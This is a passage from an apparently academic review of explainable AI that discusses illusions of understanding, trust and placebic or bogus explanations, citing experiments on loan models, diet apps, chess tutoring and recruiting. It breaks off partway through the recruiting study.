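In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that researchers need an account of understanding before they can know what their explanations should achieve. Páez starts by distinguishing knowing why something happens from understanding why. Someone who has heard on the news that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming, but may be unable to say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Answering those questions requires some idea of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding a single event requires some understanding of the system that produced it, and that understanding a single decision by a model likewise requires some understanding of the model.

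That understanding of a black box can come from the simplified stand-ins that Páez defends. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but passengers can plan a journey with it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez thinks a stand-in can work the same way if it fits the black box closely enough and its users can follow it and know where it fails. The account is pragmatic because the required closeness depends on the user and the purpose. So does the time people have to study an explanation, which researchers had neglected. None of the methods in a large 2018 survey had an accompanying experiment that measured how long people took to understand the result.

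Páez sees less value in functional understanding, which concerns what a thing is for and what it does. Someone who knows that an alarm clock beeped because its owner had set it for seven understands it functionally, while knowing that it beeped because a circuit closed is mechanistic understanding. Methods such as LIME offer only the functional kind, since they relate inputs to outputs without showing how the model works inside. According to Páez, users who vary the inputs and watch the outputs are generalising from the few cases they have tried, not really reasoning about what would happen in other cases.

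This seems too strict, and it is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, which describes tinkering with a system as a good way to learn about causes. Whether tinkering is enough depends on how many combinations of inputs there are. The lender's both-traits rule distinguishes only four kinds of applicant, so an officer who has tried all four can predict every score it will give. But a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion combinations, and an officer who has tried fifty of them can only assume that the rest behave similarly. The objection is justified in that case. It is also justified when conditions change, because a person who has only seen that a model worked on past applicants cannot foresee that it will fail on new ones.

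### Why the feeling is poor evidence

Páez admits that simplified models can give people "false assurances of comprehensibility". The philosopher J. D. Trout had already argued that explanations in general have this problem. The argument in Trout (2002), *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, is roughly as follows:

1. Scientists and laypeople accept explanations partly because they feel right.
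2. This feeling is evidence for an explanation only if it tends to accompany accurate explanations more than inaccurate ones.
3. Much of the feeling comes from hindsight and overconfidence, which affect people whether or not the explanation is accurate.
4. So the feeling is not a good reason to accept an explanation.

In astronomy, for example, Ptolemy and Copernicus were similarly confident, but only Copernicus was right about the earth's position. Ptolemy was sure that the changing length of the day would make no sense unless the earth lay at the centre of the universe. Copernicus, who put the sun there, wrote that the mind shuddered at the alternatives.

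Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% of them showed hindsight bias, remembering their estimates as more accurate than they had been. Trout points out that explanations also come after the event. The loan officer, for example, sees the chart after the model has given its score. By then a low income and a past default look like obvious grounds for refusal, although the officer might not have predicted the score from them.

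Trout cites an experiment as evidence of overconfidence. People answered questions about causes of death in the United States and gave odds that they were right. Odds of 100 to 1 imply being right 99% of the time, but people who gave those odds were right 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

Trout denies that the sense of understanding is even positively correlated with good explanation, but in this experiment the most confident answers were also the most accurate. The feeling may therefore be some evidence of understanding, though much weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment also tested knowledge of facts, and confidence in an explanation could be better or worse founded than confidence in a fact.

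De Regt, another philosopher of science, replied that understanding, conceived pragmatically, matters for knowledge. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because Trout's evidence concerns a feeling and doesn't count against the idea that understanding is an ability, which people can test by making predictions. Trout also counts some abilities as forms of understanding, such as recognising a voice by details that one never consciously noticed.

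### When clarity ends an inquiry

Trout suggested that the feeling of understanding may also prompt people to stop looking for other explanations, and Nguyen (2021) builds a theory on this idea in *The Seductions of Clarity*. Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen considers this a reasonable shortcut. Trout's advice to ignore the feeling and check predictions suits a scientific community that can work on a question for decades, but not a person who has to make many decisions in a day.

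Treating the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop inquiring leaves people vulnerable, because anything that produces the feeling early can end an inquiry before they notice the flaws. Nguyen describes two experiences that a false system of ideas has to imitate: the moment when scattered facts seem to fall into place, and the ease with which people who understand a subject can explain new cases. A conspiracy theory can provide more of both than the truth does, because its inventors don't have to get anything right. Numerical rankings can have a similar effect without any intention to deceive. The Human Development Index, for example, sums up a country's quality of life as one number, and people may stop asking what the number leaves out. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

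Although the paper's examples come from politics and bureaucracy, a feature attribution has the same attractions. It reduces a decision to a few numbers that add up exactly, and a reader can use them to tell a story about any applicant. A loan officer with forty applications to review has good reason to read the chart and move on. The officer would learn much more by running the model again without the default, but would see nothing in the chart to prompt further questions.

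Nguyen adds that people correct a misleading shortcut most easily where mistakes are obvious. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges collapse. Lenders get this kind of feedback when they approve someone who then defaults. But they rarely find out when they refuse someone who would have repaid, so a false sense of why the model refuses people can last a long time.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

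In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found a simple way to expose unfounded feelings of understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of these things worked. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and read an expert's explanation.

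People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the device, and lower still after the question. After reading the expert's account, they judged that their initial understanding had been shallow. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion. Later studies found it in experts and children, and for topics such as public policy.

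Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) summarise in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen, and mistake a vague mental picture of a device for an accurate one. They can name its main parts and take this for knowledge of how the parts work. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, so it is harder for them to check whether they can explain a device than whether they can name a capital city. And most people rarely practise explaining complicated things. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" can mean either, though someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to connect a phone rather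 than learn about radio waves.

The confusion most relevant to XAI is between naming parts and knowing the mechanism, because a feature attribution is a list of named parts. An officer who reads one learns which features the model uses and may easily assume they also know how the model combines them.

However, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand a topic after explaining something unrelated to it. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general, as well as showing them particular gaps in their knowledge.

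The gaps are often harmless too. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's understanding as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but suggests that scientists may not be so different. Science still succeeds because scientists learn to use what other people understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that the illusion may affect scientists, and considers how they could improve their explanations in response. A loan officer could leave the model's workings to its developers, as most people leave the workings of zippers to manufacturers. The illusion matters more when the officer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, because the bank is then relying on knowledge that the officer only seems to have.

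### Testing the illusion with loan predictions

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to test whether SHAP explanations produce the illusion. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as their credit history and number of dependants, and was right 83% of the time on held-out data.

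The explanations appeared in a spreadsheet that showed 16 loan requests at a time. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, blue cells marked facts that lowered it, and participants could point at a cell to see by how much. They could also load other requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. This gave them far more information than a typical refused applicant gets.

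Forty people from a university mailing list took part supervised by a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers, all with degrees, took part alone. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. The crowd workers first spent about five minutes with only the predictions. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote an account of how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and saw their answers beside the model's. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

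| Average self-rating after | Moderated (40 people) | Unmoderated (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | No such stage | 4.33 |
| SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Only the crowd workers had rated themselves before seeing the explanations, so the rise afterward comes from them alone. Of the 107 crowd workers, 53 raised their rating by at least a point. By the end, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the crowd workers rated themselves lower than they had after seeing the explanations.

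Six of the test questions asked participants to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked them to choose the borrower with the highest or lowest risk out of three. The moderated group answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. When participants chose the wrong range, it tended to be closer to the correct one than a guess would have been.

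Writing an account reduced the confidence of the moderated participants, as it had in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but had no significant effect on the crowd workers. The crowd workers spent an average of 3.8 minutes on the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues infer that explaining something to yourself reveals gaps in your understanding only if you put some effort into it. Taking the test did not by itself significantly lower ratings in either group. Most of the crowd workers became less confident only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong.

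Six of the moderated participants also thought aloud. All six noticed that the model's inputs interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They tended to generalize from a few striking cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and missed the effect of another input, such as the borrower's gender. Ordinary Shapley values hide such interactions, as they did in the loan example.

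The experiment is good evidence that people who have explored SHAP explanations overrate what they have learned, but weaker evidence that the explanations cause the illusion. Crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, on a scale where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs. Ratings rose by only 0.42 after they saw the explanations, and some of that increase may have come from spending more time with the model, since no group spent the extra time without explanations. Part of the later 1.11-point fall is also to be expected from people who had just learned that they got more than five out of eight questions wrong.

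The test also doesn't show whether the explanations improved participants' understanding, worsened it or made no difference. Participants did better than chance, but someone who had never seen the model might too, by assuming that a bad credit record raises the predicted risk. To measure the explanations' effect, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't receive them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, included such a group by randomly assigning some participants to answer the same questions without first receiving an explanation.

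The participants were also educated laypeople with no real money at stake, and Chromik and colleagues caution that doctors or professional risk managers may reason differently. But expertise is not reliable protection, and they cite research by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the pictures from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

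### Explanations that nobody reads

In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people an illusory sense of understanding the algorithm, even if they never opened the explanation. The researchers argue that this belief makes people feel empowered, and that people mistake the feeling for understanding. The illusion could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. The strength of the effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

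*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may similarly believe they know whatever they could easily find with a search engine or by asking an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access to information gets easier.

The people affected here had read no explanation, so their overconfidence cannot be blamed on misreading one, whereas participants in the loan experiment may have misread SHAP. Even a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but carries no information, has to be read or heard to have an effect. If these results apply to lending, a bank that adds a link marked "Why did I get this decision?" may make its customers feel better informed even if few of them click on it, and a perfectly faithful explanation behind the link would not prevent this.

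Ostinelli and colleagues' finding adds a psychological problem to Edwards and Veale's "transparency fallacy", because a right to explanation could reassure people who never exercise it. This is a reason not to count the availability of explanations alone as a success, but it does not show how much people learn when they read them.

### Filling the gaps with human motives

People who do read an explanation usually add something to it. In an experiment by Thorstad and Wolff (2016), a man working for the experimenters stood at the back of a lift and moved his hands apart just as the doors were closing, while an accomplice outside pressed the button to reopen them. Participants riding in the lift saw the doors reopen this way three times. Most said afterwards that the man had made the doors open, though they became less sure when they reflected on it. They had mistaken a coincidence in timing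 for a cause, and hadn't looked for a more ordinary explanation.

People tend to attribute human motives when they explain behaviour. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that they do this even with simple moving shapes. Computer science students on AI courses also attribute human-like thinking to AI systems, and do so more when an explanation is in ordinary language. The habit is unreliable even with human beings, because people who project their own reasoning onto an official can feel they understand the official's decision when they don't.

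Jacovi and colleagues use research on how people explain behaviour to work out what an explanation must include so that listeners don't fill in the gaps wrongly. In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera caused the software to misread a speed limit of 20 km/h as 50. The car drove at 50, hit a bump that the software had not detected, left the road and crashed into a wall. A full explanation covers how the software represented the situation (as a road with a limit of 50), what caused that representation (the debris), and what contributed to the crash without affecting the representation (the bump).

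A listener who hears only about the debris may expect a crash whenever the camera is dirty, although the car might have driven on safely if the road had been smooth. If they hear only about the bump, they won't learn that the car was going more than twice the legal speed. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide variety of XAI methods and found that each omits at least one of these parts. The applicant's SHAP chart, for instance, lists the default as a cause of the score but doesn't show how the model represents it. An applicant may conclude that the bank's computer considers them dishonest, when the model only uses past defaults as a statistical predictor of new ones.

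Their test of success is whether the listener's picture of the system is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system do not contradict it. Faithfulness contributes to coherence but is not strictly necessary. This test fits the view of understanding as an ability, and it allows people to learn from their mistakes. A loan officer who runs the model and gets a different score than expected has found a contradiction. The officer may discover that the model requires both traits by revising their picture until such contradictions stop.

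The test is weak because it depends on how thoroughly people check. Someone who checks only two typical applicants is almost certain to have a coherent picture. Jacovi and colleagues accept that checking has to stop at some point and leave society or regulators to decide how much is enough. If Nguyen is right about clarity, users should not make that decision, because a clear but false explanation would discourage the checks that could refute it. An independent tester would have to choose the cases and include some that the explanation is likely to get wrong.

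### Whether explanations can teach

Some experiments have found that people do learn from explanations. Warren and colleagues (2023) gave people a system that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants received causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he had drunk many units. Others received counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer. Both kinds improved participants' ability to predict the system's decisions, not just their feeling of understanding.

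The same experiment shows why researchers should measure understanding and the feeling of understanding separately. Participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations and trusted the system more when given them, but they learned just as much from causal ones. A designer who asked users only for ratings would have wrongly concluded that counterfactuals taught them more. Counterfactuals do have advantages for some purposes. Celar and Byrne (2023) found that when people decided for themselves whether to drive, counterfactuals brought their decisions closer to the system's recommendations.

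Other studies support the defenders. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2019) that found interactive explanations improved both tested and self-reported understanding. The format of an explanation also matters. In an experiment that Páez describes, 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems faster and more accurately with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. However, the explanations in that experiment were extremely simple, and the drink-driving system dealt with something most people already know a little about. Loan models combine inputs in less familiar ways, so explaining them may not bring the same gains.

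Studies from 2025 and 2026 have produced mixed results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visual XAI explanations either alone or with text that a language model had written about them. The text increased perceived understanding by almost half a standard deviation, and perceived trust also rose. A statistical analysis indicated that trust rose partly because perceived understanding did. This fits the claim of XAI advocates that explanation leads to understanding and understanding leads to trust, but the study measured both understanding and trust by self-report. The results would be the same if the text had given people only an illusion of understanding and that illusion had increased their trust.

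Explanations do not always strengthen the feeling of understanding, either. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding them less well than people who received feature-based ones. Participants in the drink-driving experiment, however, had found counterfactuals more satisfying. One participant in the loan study found the explanation very helpful but hard to trust without "knowing the mechanisms behind the AI". Many of Chromik and colleagues' participants noticed such a gap in their understanding only after they saw their test results.

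Tools that point out such gaps may be more useful than tools that make explanations feel clearer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a conversational assistant that tells users when an explanation cannot support the conclusion they want to draw, and directs them to information that can answer their question. Users did not find explanations significantly easier to understand with the assistant, but they found it more useful than a version that only disclosed the limits. This is close to Páez's requirement that users know where a simplified model fails.

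A survey by Rong and colleagues (2024), cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), found that user studies often give inconsistent results on understanding, trust, usability and performance. Some of the inconsistency probably arises because researchers use "understanding" for different abilities, such as predicting a model's output and repairing the model. An explanation that helps with one may be useless for the other.

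People can pass even an objective test of understanding without understanding the explanations. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) shows participants three image classifiers that make identical decisions on five images but have different explanations, and asks which classifier is the most accurate on other images. The researchers selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking explanations, so a participant could succeed by choosing the explanation that looked most sensible, without knowing how to read any of them. That strategy would fail badly with Guided Backpropagation, which can outline a bird whether or not the network has learned anything about birds. A harder test would include cases in which the most sensible-looking explanation belongs to a less accurate classifier.

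## Whether explanations create trust, and whether they should

Advocates of XAI expect people who understand a system to trust it. Researchers usually test this by asking people how much they trust a system or by watching whether they follow its advice. The two tests can give different results because the first measures trust, which is an attitude, and the second measures reliance, which means acting on the system's output. A loan officer might distrust the bank's model but follow it because the manager insists, or trust the model but overrule it because they trust their own judgement more. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which operators did not use automated systems that they trusted less than they trusted themselves.

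Neither test shows whether a system is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust. Visser and colleagues start from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's widely used definition of trust between people. On this definition, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions because one expects them to do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Trustworthy people are competent, well disposed towards whoever trusts them, and committed to acceptable principles. Others may still distrust them, and people often trust systems that do not deserve it.

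Some philosophers object to applying the language of trust to machines. *Keep Trusting* quotes Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. This objection makes little difference to the dispute about explanations, because an officer who calls the model "reliable" instead still has to decide when to follow it.

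Visser and colleagues report that many XAI studies assume explanations increase trust. Kästner and colleagues named this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a literature review, found the same assumption in many papers, but no clear evidence about when it holds. The papers also rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate. If an explanation reveals a fault, as LIME did with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting", it should lower trust. The hypothesis therefore can't hold for good explanations in general unless the systems they explain are all good too.

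### Does trusting mean not checking?

Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi connect trust with giving up control, a view that Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*. An objection to the XAI programme follows from this view:

1. To trust a system with a task is to rely on it without monitoring how it does the task.
2. An explanation is useful because it helps people examine an output and decide whether to accept it.
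3. People who examine each output are monitoring the system.
4. So people who use explanations as intended do not trust the system, and people who trust it have no use for explanations.

The AI researchers Atf and Lewis describe a dilemma in an article on why explanations often fail to raise trust. Explanations prompt people to assess an AI system critically, while full trust implies not constantly doubting it. A loan officer who checks every explanation against the applicant's file, for example, has not really handed the task over to the system.

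The usual reply is that XAI should aim at warranted trust, and that checking can provide the warrant. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi et al. (2021) call trust warranted if the system has the abilities the user expects of it. If the system's behaviour changes and the user's trust stays the same, the trust was not warranted. Suppose the officer compares the first hundred explanations with the files, finds that the model used sensible grounds, and afterwards looks at one in twenty. The officer then monitors the model much less because of what the checks revealed.

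*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by Ferrario, Loi and Eleonora Viganò, distinguishes several levels of trust. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on something without assessing it, while reflective trust requires a judgement that it is reliable at the task. In paradigmatic trust, someone relies on a system without monitoring it because they justifiably believe it is trustworthy. Ferrario and Loi hold that explanations foster trust only if they produce paradigmatic trust.

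One can also reject the first premise. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats trust as a matter of degree that depends partly on how closely someone monitors a system, so an officer who checks one score in twenty trusts the model more than one who checks half of them. Visser and colleagues suggest that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that a person can hold at once, as in "trust but verify", but they admit that researchers have done little to test this idea.

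These replies answer the objection, but they justify explanations only as a way to decide whether a model deserves trust. They give no reason to expect that busy officers who get an explanation with every score will both read it carefully and trust the model more. Checking explanations also warrants trust only if the checker can tell a good one from a bad one. An officer could read a hundred SHAP charts for the rule that requires both a low income and a past default, think every chart looked sensible, and come to trust a rule they had misunderstood.

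A good track record might warrant trust without any explanation. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the kinds of trust appropriate to AI do not require explainability. Ning Fan replied that opaque systems cannot be trusted appropriately. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, partly defends Baron, whose case depends on having enough evidence from past performance. Baron's position is strong when new cases resemble old ones, but weaker otherwise. The pneumonia model, for example, rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. A hospital would not have learned from the model's record not to use it to decide whom to treat, but might have learned this from an explanation that mentioned asthma.

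*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues from the limits of explanation to a conclusion similar to Baron's. It models explaining as a search through networks of knowledge, and finds that the more experts know, the harder it may be for them to explain their insights, even if they communicate perfectly and want to help. People would then always need some trust in AI, because explanations would run out. But this result comes from a model of explanation, and doesn't show how often explanations run out for real users.

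An applicant who is refused a loan cannot check a hundred cases, as a loan officer can, and must trust whoever did. This is a reason to agree with *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021), which recommends making both the AI system and the social and technical context around it worthy of trust.

### The photocopier experiment

The defence of checking assumes that people respond to what an explanation contains. A well-known experiment from the 1970s suggests that they sometimes respond only to its form. The psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz studied 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go first, either without giving a reason, with an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or with a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was either small (five pages) or large (twenty pages). These are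 the shares of people who agreed:

| Size of favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Twenty pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Everybody who wants to use a photocopier has to make copies, so the empty reason gave people no information. It still worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but when the favour was large, it worked no better than giving no reason. People apparently paid more attention to the content of the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

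The second row makes it harder to apply the result to XAI, because decisions about loans, parole or medical treatment are not small favours. Also, the experiment measured compliance rather than trust. Someone may let a stranger go first out of politeness, without judging whether the stranger is reliable.

### Empty explanations of an algorithm

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the small-favour version for software. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten got no explanations. Ten got placebic (empty) explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten learned that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and saw how certain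 its recommendations were. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the median answers on trust.

| Statement | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The information is believable | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 3 | 4 | 4 |
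| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The placebic and real explanations produced similar answers, although the real ones did better on the most direct question about trust. Both groups also rated their understanding of the algorithm similarly. The app recommended a salad for lunch, which four people in each of these groups chose and nobody in the group without an explanation did.

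Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. The salad result shows why that was sensible. If four of the 20 people in the two groups were going to choose salad with or without placebic explanations, all four would have landed in the same group about 9% of the time. The placebic explanations also had some content. In one, users read that the recommended meal would give them the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the explanation still included a promise of the best result, which the group without explanations never saw. Three of the people who rejected the salad mentioned that promise.

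The researchers had simulated the recommendations, so even the "real" explanations did not describe a working algorithm. The experiment compares uninformative statements with informative-sounding ones, and cannot show whether people would trust a faithful explanation more than an unfaithful one.

Researchers usually compare people who get explanations with people who get none, and credit any difference to what the explanations contained. Eiband and colleagues' most useful contribution was to propose adding a group that gets placebic explanations, which convey no real information, as medical researchers do with sugar pills. If that group reports as much trust as the group with real explanations, the content made no difference to trust.

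They also suggested that an app might use placebic explanations as a stopgap until it has enough data for real ones, though they worried that designers might use them to deceive. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people what they need to decide for themselves. A placebic explanation can only enforce trust. A developer who lacks the data for a real explanation could say so, which would also be more useful to the user.

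### Three later tests

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert randomly assigned 37 students aged 13 to 18 to three versions of a website that recommended maths exercises. In the placebo version, the explanation for a recommendation was "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" (Wiski was the site's name). The real explanations included a statement that the exercise matched the student's level, an estimate of how many attempts it would take, and a graph of how many attempts other students had needed.

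The placebo did not raise trust significantly on any measure. Some students complained that it explained nothing, although one wrote "thus I trust the algorithm". Compared with both the placebo and no explanation, real explanations raised a trust score that combined many questions. But that score included how transparent the site seemed, so explanations could raise it without making anyone more willing to trust the site. With real explanations, students also rated the site as more competent, which is better evidence of trust. When the researchers asked students directly whether they trusted the recommendations, real explanations made no significant difference.

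The students behaved more like the people at the photocopier. Both explanation groups accepted more recommendations than the group without explanations. Accepting a maths exercise is a small favour, and the placebo seems to have increased compliance without increasing trust. Each group had only 12 or 13 students, so neither finding is secure.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. During practice, an assistant recommended moves with no explanation, with an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") or with an actionable one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Participants then solved puzzles without help.

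The researchers expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than none at all, but satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups of about 30 people each. One possible reason, which the researchers mention, is that explanations temporarily blurred the rest of the screen and may have annoyed people. No group reported on trust. The researchers still present their results as support for the claim that almost any explanation increases satisfaction, although their comparison with the group that received no explanations does not support this.

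The puzzle scores, which rewarded speed and few mistakes, were more informative. During practice, people given empty explanations scored significantly higher than people given none (0.130 against 0.119). But when they had to solve puzzles without help, they averaged 0.102, significantly less than the 0.129 averaged by people who had received actionable explanations. The actionable group did not do significantly better on this test than people who had received no explanation. Yet participants did not rate the actionable explanations as more explanatory than the empty ones, so a developer who relied on ratings would have had no reason to prefer the actionable ones.

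Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested "bogus" explanations, which sound informative but are false. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also read explanations written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to justify the prediction with a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery. Participants knew that the system had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but none of them pointed out the inconsistency.

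Spillner and colleagues report that people given bogus explanations followed the system slightly less than people given none, but the difference was not significant. Seven of the 40 people with explanations changed at least one answer to match the system, compared with ten of the 40 without. On average, both groups accepted 8% of the predictions that contradicted their own. Reported trust was higher with explanations, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 without them on a scale from −2 to 2, though only 31 people answered those questions. Participants had committed to an answer before seeing the system's, which probably made them reluctant to change it. The study gives no good evidence that bogus explanations persuade people, but it suggests that people can find an explanation plausible without acting on it.

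Eiband and colleagues found signs that an empty explanation produces as much trust as a real one, but Ooge and colleagues did not, and the chess study measured something else. These experiments therefore do not show that the effect is general. They are better evidence against assuming that explanations work because of their content, since few XAI studies test this by comparing real explanations with empty ones.

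### What a correlation with trust can show

Atf and Lewis (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of 90 studies, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, and found a statistically significant correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call it "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. A correlation of this size means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment that gave explanations to half of its participants, it would mean that a randomly chosen person with an explanation reported more trust than one without about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

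The results also vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78, which means that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies and not chance. An explanation may therefore raise trust considerably in one setting and barely raise it, or even lower it, in another. A designer can't learn much from the average of 0.2 about how a particular explanation will affect a particular group of users.

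On average, then, the explainability-trust hypothesis appears to hold, but only weakly. But this doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. Suppose people rate their trust in two models from 1 to 7. One model is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, and each has the same number of users.

| | No explanations | Explanations that raise all trust | Explanations that reveal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
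| Trust in the better model | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust in the worse model | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Average trust | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The explanations in the middle column would produce a positive correlation with trust, although they don't help people tell the models apart. Those in the last column do what DARPA wanted, but average trust stays at 4 and the correlation is zero. In a meta-analysis of reported trust, only the useless explanations would count as a success.

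de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, ran an experiment that resembles this example. They analysed data from 211 people who played a game in which they decided whether to eat mushrooms, with advice from an AI system. Each person played once with a model that was 96% accurate and once with one that was 60% accurate. Some people saw LIME explanations, some saw counterfactual explanations, and the rest saw only the advice.

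People who saw LIME explanations rated the systems higher on a questionnaire about qualities such as competence and reliability (an average of 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.50 without explanations). The increase did not depend significantly on which model they used, which is the pattern in the middle column. Counterfactual explanations had no significant effect on these ratings, and neither kind of explanation had a significant effect when the researchers asked directly about trust.

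People's behaviour was closer to the last column. With the better model, people who saw LIME explanations followed 93% of the advice, and those who saw none followed 84%. With the worse model, the figures were 75% and 84%. By this measure, LIME made people follow the worse model less, so only the questionnaire results fit De Brito Duarte and colleagues' warning that explanations seem to cause overreliance when a model performs badly.

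This is one of the more encouraging results for XAI, but the game made it easy to learn which model was better, because players found out after each decision whether the mushroom had been safe. Loan officers rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they would have much less chance to discover that the model's explanations accompanied bad advice.

### Surprise as a reason for distrust

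People may also lose trust when an output surprises them, and an explanation could make a wrong output more surprising by revealing what the system got wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026) with 218 people, 88 of whom had experience as recruiters. Participants read the CVs of six applicants for an office job and rated each applicant's suitability from 0% to 100% after seeing an AI system's rating. Three of the system's ratings were accurate, and three were 40% too low.

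Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the rating. When the rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had greatly lowered the rating, even though the CV showed that the grade was above average. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong.

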